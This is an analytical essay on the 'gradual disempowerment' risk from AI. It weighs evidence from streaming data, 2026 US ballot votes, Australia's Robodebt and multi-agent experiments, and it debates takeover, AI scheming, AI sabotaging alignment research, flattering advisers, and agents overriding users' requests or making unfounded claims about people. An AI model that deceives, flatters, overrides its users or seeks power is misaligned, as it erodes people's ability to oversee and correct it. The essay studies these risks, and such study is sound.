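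Davidson was not persuaded by the example, arguing that people would own the AI systems that made culture and so would still control what shaped their preferences. Davidson added that Musk had generally lost influence through ideas that were bad for him, which is how harmful ideas are supposed to be corrected. Another defender of the argument replied that owners already produce clickbait because it is profitable. Companies could compete to make whatever attracted the most clicks without their shareholders ever having to decide what the public should believe.

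That reply seems right about ownership, since a shareholder in a media company has about as much control over the culture it produces as a pension saver has over the companies in her fund. Davidson's point about imitation depends on whether people can see who is being harmed, and the thumbs-up ratings suggest that often they can't. A woman who loses a friend over a message a chatbot wrote will probably warn others, but a man who has come to believe his neighbours are spying on him may recommend the chatbot that agreed with him.

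Another commenter was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though he argued against its interests, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control ran only 1 per cent of the systems producing content, their content might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could then choose the side they found more appealing. This would work only if people could find those groups' content and tell who had made it.

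### What people play on Deezer

Music provides a rough test of these arguments, because the French streaming service Deezer counts both the AI-generated tracks it receives and how often people play them. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported in October that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 early in 2025. On peak days they were more than half of all uploads, but AI tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

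Up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) also gives this figure. Typically, a fraudster uploads thousands of tracks and uses software to play them and collect royalties. If the rate was still 85 per cent in 2026, genuine plays of AI music made up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. This fraud is a small example of machines both making and consuming culture, although people still receive the money.

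So machines can produce half of the new music without attracting much of an audience, as Davidson would expect. But the comparison favors human musicians, because the streams include everything that people have recorded. Most new songs by unknown people also get very few plays, so it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human ones uploaded in the same month.

Deezer also helps listeners avoid AI music by labeling it, and has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. On Spotify, by contrast, AI-generated bands have attracted millions of streams with no disclosure that they are AI-generated, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). The low figure on Deezer therefore reflects the company's decision as well as its listeners' taste.

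Without labels, few listeners could have chosen for themselves. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* describes a survey in which people heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97 per cent could not tell which was which. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reported in November that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data showed that 57 per cent of people had some. If the two groups are comparable, at least 31 per cent had some without knowing it. Most people in the survey wanted labels, so there is demand for human music, but people can act on it only if someone tells them what they are hearing.

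None of this tests Kulveit's claim that culture forms preferences, because nearly all of Deezer's listeners acquired their tastes from human musicians. Fully AI-generated songs have been common for only two or three years. A better test would be whether children who hear them now still prefer human music at 20, when they can see the labels and choose.

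## Would people notice and stop it?

People can often use one part of society to correct what they dislike in another. Voters can tax firms that stop paying wages, newspapers can turn the public against a government, and a parliament can restrict entertainment that harms children. A society that kept one of these institutions working could use it to repair the others. People would lose control permanently only if these checks failed together and nobody reversed the process in time.

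### How one repair creates the next problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and culture can carry harmful influence as easily as good. Lobbying can win a charity a law against child labour, but it can also win a polluter an exemption from clean air rules. Governments have used their control of information to justify seizing property, and have used popular beliefs to justify legal discrimination. If AI-run firms stop serving people's interests, the firms' money can push the state and culture away from those interests too.

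Repairs create a new problem because they shift the burden to whichever institution makes them. Suppose a woman earns £30,000 a year and pays £6,000 of it in tax. Software takes over her job, so the government taxes the firms that own the software and pays her £24,000 a year. She has as much to spend as before. But the government would have lost £6,000 a year if she had emigrated while she was working, whereas it would save £24,000 a year if she emigrated now.

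Culture presents the same difficulty. A government that restricts machine-made media to protect its citizens also gains power over what they read about the government. Frequent referendums would give citizens more power over the state, but whatever had shaped the citizens' opinions would then influence the state too.

Citizens can safely depend on the state for their incomes if they firmly control it. The danger arises if the state is also losing its reasons to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because officials have the same incentives as firms to delegate work to automated systems.

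### One turn of the loop

The wholesaler's trade could go through a full turn like this:

1. The wholesaler and its competitors automate most of their office work. Profits rise and payrolls shrink.
2. The firms give part of the extra profit to their trade association, which spends it on election campaigns, friendly research and jobs for former officials. The office workers' union has lost members, so it has less to spend against them.
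3. Parliament drops a bill that would have required a person to approve large contracts.
4. The firms' advertising and success persuade people that human approval is old-fashioned. Fewer students train for the work, and fewer voters remember the bill.
5. Firms that had held back now face no legal requirement and little public disapproval, so they automate too. Profits rise again, and the association has more to spend.

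The people involved are all pursuing ordinary interests. Kulveit and colleagues see people acting on similar interests already: AI companies oppose some regulation because they want to protect future profits, governments compete in AI research, and some people try to reduce the stigma of romance with a chatbot.

How much damage the loop does depends on how strongly each loss leads to the next. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence, lose 1 point in the first round of automation, and then lose k times as much in each round as in the one before. If k is 0.5, the losses are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and never total more than 2 points. For any k below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), so people would lose about 10 points if k were 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses never shrink. At 1.1, people would have no influence left after 26 rounds.

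Nobody has measured k, but the history of the tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues offer as a warning, suggests that k can stay below 1. The industry spent decades influencing American politicians and public opinion, yet the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. Doctors, courts and state governments had their own money and motives, and cigarette makers could not replace them. AI companies might eventually supply the medical research, court clerks and government lawyers, which would make the companies' influence harder to resist.

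### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe how each change speeds up the next, but say little about how changes provoke people to stop them. On Jedlička's reading, people in their scenario only look on as society moves towards catastrophe.

People respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it can. If the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, whether AI really caused them hardly matters politically. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it, and researchers have already told CBS News that the time to prepare is now. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI development before the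 feared technology arrives.

Organised resistance to machines also has a long history. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

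Countries will differ too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control the technology and what people hear about it, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička thinks these differences make it unlikely that all countries would slide into disempowerment together. Even in a country that had followed the gradual scenario for years, people might suddenly revolt, since revolutions usually surprise experts and often the revolutionaries themselves.

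The objection about onlookers is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not manage to, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the government and the public. But they discuss protest mainly to explain how AI could help a state prevent it. The objection still shows that they have not established that people would stay passive for as long as the scenario requires.

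Jedlička's critique does not show that people would be safe, and someone could accept all of it and be just as worried about the future. Jedlička predicts conflict, perhaps between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. Jedlička also concedes that if a government suppresses a revolt, the existing order may come out stronger and last for decades or even permanently.

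### Why resistance might fail

Resistance may come too late. In the example of the loop, suppose that k is 1.1 when nobody resists and 0.8 when people do.

| When people start to resist | Total influence they lose |
|---|---|
| After the first loss | 5 points |
| After 10 losses | 25 points |
| After 20 losses | 82 points |
| Never | All 100 points |

The same effort preserves far more influence if it starts early. The table understates this difference because it assumes that resistance works equally well whenever it starts. After 20 losses, people would have only 43 points of influence left to resist with.

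Jedlička's own examples suggest that resistance works better when employers still need the people who resist. Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime and sent some 12,000 troops against the Luddites, whose trades declined despite their resistance. The courts hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500, but farmers needed local labourers for the harvest and were slow to bring the threshing machines back. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike, during which the studios had almost nobody to write scripts. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the theory that people's influence comes from being needed.

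Resistance may also be local. The differences between countries that Jedlička emphasises would let some countries resist, but they would also let companies move elsewhere. Competition might then reward the countries that delegated most to automated systems.

### What Americans resisted in 2026

The United States in 2026 offers an early test of whether people would notice, and most adults there were already concerned about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC in late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely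 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

People were much less sure whom to trust with the job. Labow reports that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. One in ten adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to help decide whom to vote for.

In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres in 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Seventy-seven per cent of voters opposed the data centres, and citizens rather than politicians had started more than half of the measures (Mahoney, *Revolting Against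 Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

These votes are evidence against the second step of the loop, in which money buys political influence. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of campaign groups that spent millions on the elections with little success. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The new governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in building data centres. But residents can see what is at stake when they vote on a nearby data centre. Money may have more influence when Congress is settling the wording of a bill that few people will read.

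The voters' reasons were mostly unrelated to gradual disempowerment. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control, and Mahoney adds pollution. Local control is the most closely related, since people wanted a say in what companies built near them. But a town can win control over construction and still let software decide its residents' benefit claims.

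Restrictions on data centres might accidentally slow delegation to AI by making computing scarcer and AI more expensive, but the effect would probably be small. If a client tries a $20 AI agent first and pays a freelancer $500 for the 60 per cent of projects where the agent fails, the average project costs $320. Doubling the agent's price to $40 raises that average only to $340.

### Proposals from inside the industry

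Some of the people who build AI also want to be able to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It now has 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

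The signatories worry that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. But they describe the same trap that the ten firms that gave up human control were in, where each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A few signatories also mention slower changes. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, comments that people need time to understand how society will change when many humans use AI together.

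In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the most advanced AI. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The dangers he discusses are mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model. Even if an evaluator found a purchasing system honest, secure and obedient, the wholesaler's directors could still lose the ability to run their firm without it.

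Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. For now, the main national agreement is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signing also came with support for building more data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), which voters rejected five weeks later.

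| Response in 2026 | Main concern | Likely effect on gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC poll | Speed, human control, jobs | None until politicians act on it |
| Data centre votes | Bills, land, pollution, local control | Small, through dearer computing |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI research outrunning human control | Indirect: more time to adapt |
| Amodei's principles | Misuse, loss of control of a model | Indirect: more time to adapt |
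| White House accord | Safety controls inside companies | Very little |

Jedlička is right that people resist, and they began well before AI had taken most jobs. But almost none of this resistance would have stopped a ministry from delegating its decisions to AI. The best counterargument is that movements often widen their aims. People who first organised over electricity bills now have local groups and sympathetic governors, which they could later use to oppose something else.

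### How Australia stopped Robodebt

People have reversed an automated government system before. In 2016 Australia automated the recovery of welfare overpayments in a scheme known as Robodebt. Officials had investigated about 20,000 cases a year by hand, while the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it removed the official who would have checked each case.

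The program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the program would count A$500 of earnings in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100, the program would calculate that she owed A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all. People then had to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

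People noticed the problems with Australia's Robodebt scheme almost at once. By January 2017 they were comparing letters online, and journalists were reporting their cases. In March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal the ruling or stop the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few other claimants could use this one. In June a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme. In May 2019 voters re-elected the government that ran it.

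Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, finally ended Australia's Robodebt scheme by taking two women's cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which avoided a judgment. In November it stopped relying on income averaging alone, and eight days later it conceded in court that the second woman's debt was unlawful. It had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. A later government set up a royal commission, which in July 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

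It took about three years from the first public complaints to stop Robodebt, and another three and a half to establish how it had happened. Stopping it required claimants who could check the calculations, reporters willing to publish their stories, publicly funded lawyers who could sue the government, a court with power over ministers, and a government that obeyed the court. Internal checks had failed, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income was probably unlawful.

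This is somewhat encouraging, because people did most of it through ordinary institutions and without special knowledge of computers. But the conditions were favourable, because the harm came in a letter that named a sum of money, and a payslip could disprove that sum. If the program had used a secret formula with 400 variables, the student could not have shown it was wrong. If it had paid everyone correctly while officials forgot how to do the work, nobody would have had a reason to go to court.

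### Why slow harms draw weak responses

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments will neglect gradual losses of control. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and ignore slower problems that may matter more. Sahoo expects AI systems that select and amplify news to strengthen this tendency, because they favour whatever holds attention.

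Neglecting slow problems does lasting damage. A ministry might hire an economist to study long-term changes, then assign her to a bank failure one year and a flood the next. Eventually she leaves for a job where she can finish her research. After enough departures like hers, nobody at the ministry can describe the slow problem. Each crisis also makes human discussion look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more decisions to automated systems. They then get less practice at judging and become less able to challenge the systems, which keep acting on the values people gave them at the start, even if people's moral views have since changed.

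In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to challenge these decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for important but unexciting problems, delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real governments, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

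Governments do sometimes act on slow problems. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and countries agreed to cut their use in 1987. Even then, it probably helped that the damage was visible, since scientists had reported a hole over Antarctica two years earlier. The American resistance of 2026 fits this pattern, because voters had their greatest success against large buildings and rising bills, which were easy to notice.

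### Does slowness give people time?

Davidson draws the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. By the time people see a takeover or an AI-assisted coup coming, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be trying to stop them. A gradual loss of control would let people watch the problem develop, understand it far better than they can today and use advanced AI to help solve it. If everyone were losing out, they would all have a strong incentive to fix it. Davidson concludes that much of the work can wait.

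The comparison with takeover is convincing, since a society that makes a mistake about a slow process may get another chance. The advice to wait is less convincing, because some precautions are much easier to take early. A ministry that still employs people who can decide claims by hand only has to keep some of them in practice. Twenty years later, it would have to train new people without help from anyone who had done the job.

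Davidson's argument also assumes that people mainly lack understanding. With Robodebt, claimants and journalists understood the error within months, but nearly three more years passed before anyone could make the government stop. An AI assistant could have told every recipient within a minute that the debt was wrong, and might have helped thousands of them appeal at once. But the government would have learned nothing new from it, because its own lawyers had already told it about the problem in 2014.

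## Would AI systems that follow their users' intentions prevent it?

The Robodebt ministers ignored a warning about harm to other people, but they might have paid more attention to a warning that they were about to lose their own power. Several researchers who take AI risk seriously think gradual disempowerment is unlikely for this reason. They argue that if AI systems are honest and do what their users want, people can ask them what is likely to happen, and anyone who learns that she is about to lose control can change what she is doing.

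### Asking for a warning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case while debating Kulveit and others online. He expects the people who run companies and governments to ask their AI systems what would happen if these institutions were organised in different ways, and to reject any option predicted to leave everyone in charge powerless. In his view, they don't need to be public-spirited or to cooperate with anyone, because shareholders and board members already want to keep their power.

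People don't have to give up automation to keep their influence. An AI system that follows its owner's intentions can compete as hard as any other and still let the owner decide what to do with the proceeds. It could copy, on the owner's behalf, any strategy that would win influence for an AI system with its own aims. Researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, people who start with 90 per cent of the world's influence can keep roughly that share, as they did in the earlier example where AI systems invested their capital.

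Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, listed three conditions that would together make total disempowerment unlikely. The first is "baseline alignment", meaning that developers can prevent AI systems from lying flagrantly or tampering with measurements. The second is that no powerful society gives AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is confident they share human values. The third is that countries avoid a war that could destroy humanity. Under these conditions, politicians would still know what the state's systems were doing, and could win votes by promising to stop anything obviously terrible. Roger isn't sure the first condition will be met, and thinks there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI systems able to replace people would scheme against them.

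In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that every convincing version of the gradual disempowerment story either depends on misaligned AI or leaves a few people in charge. Researchers already study both misalignment and power concentration, so he considers gradual disempowerment a useful way of thinking about those two risks but doubts that it is an important risk of its own.

### Whom the systems obey

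Kulveit accepts the dilemma if "aligned" means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he uses a more common meaning, in which an aligned system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks a society full of such systems could still drift into disempowerment, because companies and states will align them with their own interests, and these organisations serve people less well than they seem to.

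Kulveit imagines a woman asking an honest AI adviser about gradual disempowerment. The adviser politely tells her that she is on course to lose control and that only a massive reform of government would help. It can't advise her on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and the government's overseers are watching, so it offers her mental health advice instead. Her situation hasn't improved, even though the adviser told her the truth and did what its makers intended.

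Greenblatt replies that people who control an organisation are unlikely to put an AI system that ignores their wishes in charge of it. This is persuasive for a major shareholder or a prime minister, but it doesn't apply to the woman in Kulveit's example, who has no say over the organisations whose systems she would need to change.

Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author told Roger that preventing lies would not be enough, because businesses do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation without saying anything false. A chief executive who discovers that her company is doing harm can shut down a department, but if all her competitors are doing the same thing, the harm continues and her company loses money. The ten firms that gave up human control would have faced this problem even if every director had understood the game perfectly.

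### What it costs to stay in charge

One defender of the argument described a contest between two groups, each made up of people and AI systems, in which only the more powerful group survives the week. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same thing but requires that its people stay in charge. The defender expects Group A to survive but its people to lose power.

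Greenblatt thinks that B's condition would barely disadvantage B if researchers had solved alignment. B's AI could do everything A's did and still defer to people about how the resources are eventually used. Keeping people alive would not hold B back much either, since by his estimate feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of the world's output. B would therefore have nearly an even chance.

If researchers had not solved alignment, B would have to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposes that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that a month's work gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. B can spend that month and still win only if it starts more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it would be if alignment were solved. Greenblatt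 would blame that loss on misalignment and not on gradual disempowerment.

Much depends on whether B bears this loss once or every year. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. If B gives up a tenth of its resources and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47 per cent of the total. If B grows by 20 per cent a year and A by 25 per cent, B's share falls to 31 per cent after 20 years and about 11 per cent after 50. Greenblatt expects a single loss. That seems right for owners who only want the proceeds, but people who want to understand and approve what their systems do will have to give up some growth every year.

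### Advice people would rather not hear

Honest advice helps only people who listen to it. When Davidson argued that leaders would want truthful AI, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument asked why leaders so often appoint bad advisers now. The defender cited a "law of conservation of wisdom" suggested by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, which holds that an AI system that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez, for example, could have consulted the world's best economists, and they would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. Byrnes also sees the case for optimism and is undecided.

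Davidson himself described a version of this worry. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies sell it to them. The companies don't like to admit this even internally, so their own owners and staff may lose access to honest systems. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. A minority still insists on the truth, but everyone else takes its warnings as attacks.

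Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doesn't consider it a major threat. AI systems will have to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees will also have strong reasons to want honest systems for their own use. However, a forecast that people will slowly lose control over 50 years is extremely hard to check. Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations that had misled them, which suggests that some flattery does help sell AI systems.

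### Do smarter advisers make agreement easier?

People who believe a warning may still be unable to act on it alone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even a perfectly loyal AI representative for every person might not solve collective-action problems in people's favour. He made this argument in the discussion below *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that supports the paper. He isn't certain, and says his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

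His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat as capable as any human. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. But the more sophisticated ones might try to be the first to commit to their demands, and the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared it would eventually leave them powerless.

Suppose two states each spend 10 units a year on weapons aimed at the other. A treaty would save them 20 in total, which they could divide through payments or trade. If one state binds itself to accept no less than 15, the other is better off taking 5 than getting nothing, so each state's diplomats try to commit first. If both commit to 15 at once, their demands add up to 30, more than the 20 available, and there is no treaty. Smarter diplomats would be better at finding good deals but also at making binding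 threats.

They would also have to trust each other's systems. As Davidson points out, one country's AI could verify that another's would keep a promise only by inspecting all its code and training data. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, would pass secrets back to the first country.

Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side. But the representatives can't create wealth as freely as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. The comparison is weakest in its reliance on humans who work for themselves, because their counterparts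 would be AI systems that serve no person. Greenblatt could fairly ask why anyone with a loyal system would have allowed those systems to take over.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a small version of Duvenaud's question. They created 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients urgently needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. Either one AI agent served everybody, or each user had a separate agent that could usually message the others.

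Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. In the joint orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. The table gives average scores for two of Anthropic's models in the other three settings, where 100 per cent is the best possible result.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
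|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Many of the failures were mundane. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the joint bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not yet reached its working memory. Messaging between agents didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents scored 81 per cent without it and about 70 per cent with it.

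Simple changes solved much of the problem. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, the clinic teams scored 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5, better than the single agent had done without those instructions. For the joint bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked each agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 45 per cent in reruns without this block.

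A warning can cause AI agents to coordinate badly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on a GPT model choose between routes. When the researchers added one sentence saying that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded on to one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people mostly benefited from this, averaging 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

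Agents that reason alike may need a way to tell themselves apart. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine Google Gemini agents a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from about 5 out of 8 to more than 7. It made no difference for Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice every time.

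These experiments support Duvenaud's modest claim that loyal agents don't automatically produce a good result for the group. They are weak evidence about whole societies, because the agents had only minutes or hours to deal with each other and Paliskara and colleagues did not test teams of people on the same tasks. The experiments also don't show whether coordination improves with intelligence. Opus 5, the stronger model, lost more points than Sonnet 5 by working in teams in two of the three settings in the table, but it lost a smaller proportion of the single agent's score in two of the three.

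Each remedy required somebody with authority over all the agents, such as the clinic or the owner of the booking system. States in an arms race have no such authority above them. In politics, using a single agent for everyone would mean handing all the competing parties' decisions to one system, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

### If AI is only partly aligned

So far the argument has assumed that AI does what its users want, but developers can't yet guarantee this. In the joint orders and bookings in *Worse Together*, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person in 58 per cent of runs with Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Sonnet 5. The count is uncertain because Opus 5 itself classified the claims, and the researchers did not check its classifications against human judgments. Agents also overrode someone's request in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs,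 though some users might have been happy for their agent to override a stranger's request. Andrew Lampinen, who co-wrote the paper, works at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research.

Partial misalignment would make gradual disempowerment more likely. An AI adviser that is slightly too eager to please may leave out the warning that Greenblatt's argument depends on. Competition may also force people to use systems they know are flawed. One defender of the argument expects that even if researchers work out how to build safe systems, people won't adopt them because they will perform so much worse than unsafe ones. In Davidson's most extreme version, people who want to keep up have to use AI that gives them a tiny amount of value and diverts more than 99 per cent to its own ends.

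Disempowerment could also make misalignment more dangerous. Even terrible governments have mostly kept their citizens alive, and a commenter suggested that this was because the governments needed them. Similarly, fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy depended on people, but could do much more damage once they were no longer needed.

Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI is persistently somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He doubts that AI would stay that way. The process would take several years, and in that time people could set millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, to work on alignment. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned, and the successors would do better alignment work in turn. If they sabotaged the research,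 the danger would be an ordinary takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

Davidson admits there could be exceptions. A system that pursued only its own reward might neither help nor sabotage the work, and alignment might get harder as AI took on more complex tasks. His argument also requires people to give the problem to AI while they can still use the answer. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that asking an aligned AI to prevent disempowerment could work as a fallback, but warns that people may already have taken steps they can't reverse, such as making extremely capable systems available to everyone.

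### Power concentration as a rival diagnosis

If Greenblatt and Davidson are right, most people could still lose nearly all their influence. Greenblatt himself doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that it could then produce totalitarian states more stable than any in history. People still have a good deal of power to lose. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

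Davidson points out that power could become concentrated without a coup if the elite simply let markets and culture take their course. But a small ruling group with obedient AI could still change direction and give power back, which nobody could do if no human were in charge. Some people also think that whether any human stays in control determines whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe. One commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else, as long as AI still obeyed him. Another commenter found this disgusting.

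People who concentrate power might also lose it to AI later. One of the paper's authors imagines leaders accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Leaders who refused would be weaker in the meantime and might not survive to benefit from their caution. This could happen without any mistake by the AI, since it would be carrying out a deal its owner understood. Davidson replies that an owner could instead hand over power to an AI that represented her interests. That seems the better bargain, unless the AI that seeks power for itself is also much more effective.

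### Why the probabilities can't be compared

Some participants in this debate have put numbers on their views.

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | People gradually cede control to AI, which leads to extinction | 50%, in addition to 35% for extinction after an early loss of control |
| A commenter on the paper | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy | About 40% |
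| Davidson | All humans lose power although researchers have solved alignment | A tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment |

The highest figure comes from Critch (2024), who put the chance of gradual extinction at 50 per cent in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Critch expected four-fifths of this risk, or 40 percentage points, to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. Another version of the essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives 44 points for that decade, which would make the total 55 per cent. The 50 per cent excludes worlds that had already ended through an early loss of control, so Critch's chance of gradual extinction in the remaining 65 per cent of worlds is 50/65, or about 77 per cent.

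These are personal judgments about different events. Critch counts only extinction, while the commenter's 40 per cent includes futures in which everyone lives comfortably under a dictator. Davidson assumes that researchers have solved alignment and gives only a ratio. By that ratio, a 40 per cent chance of the alternatives would imply a 4 per cent chance of total disempowerment, and a 10 per cent chance would imply 1 per cent. He and the commenter might therefore agree if nearly all of the commenter's 40 per cent were power concentration.

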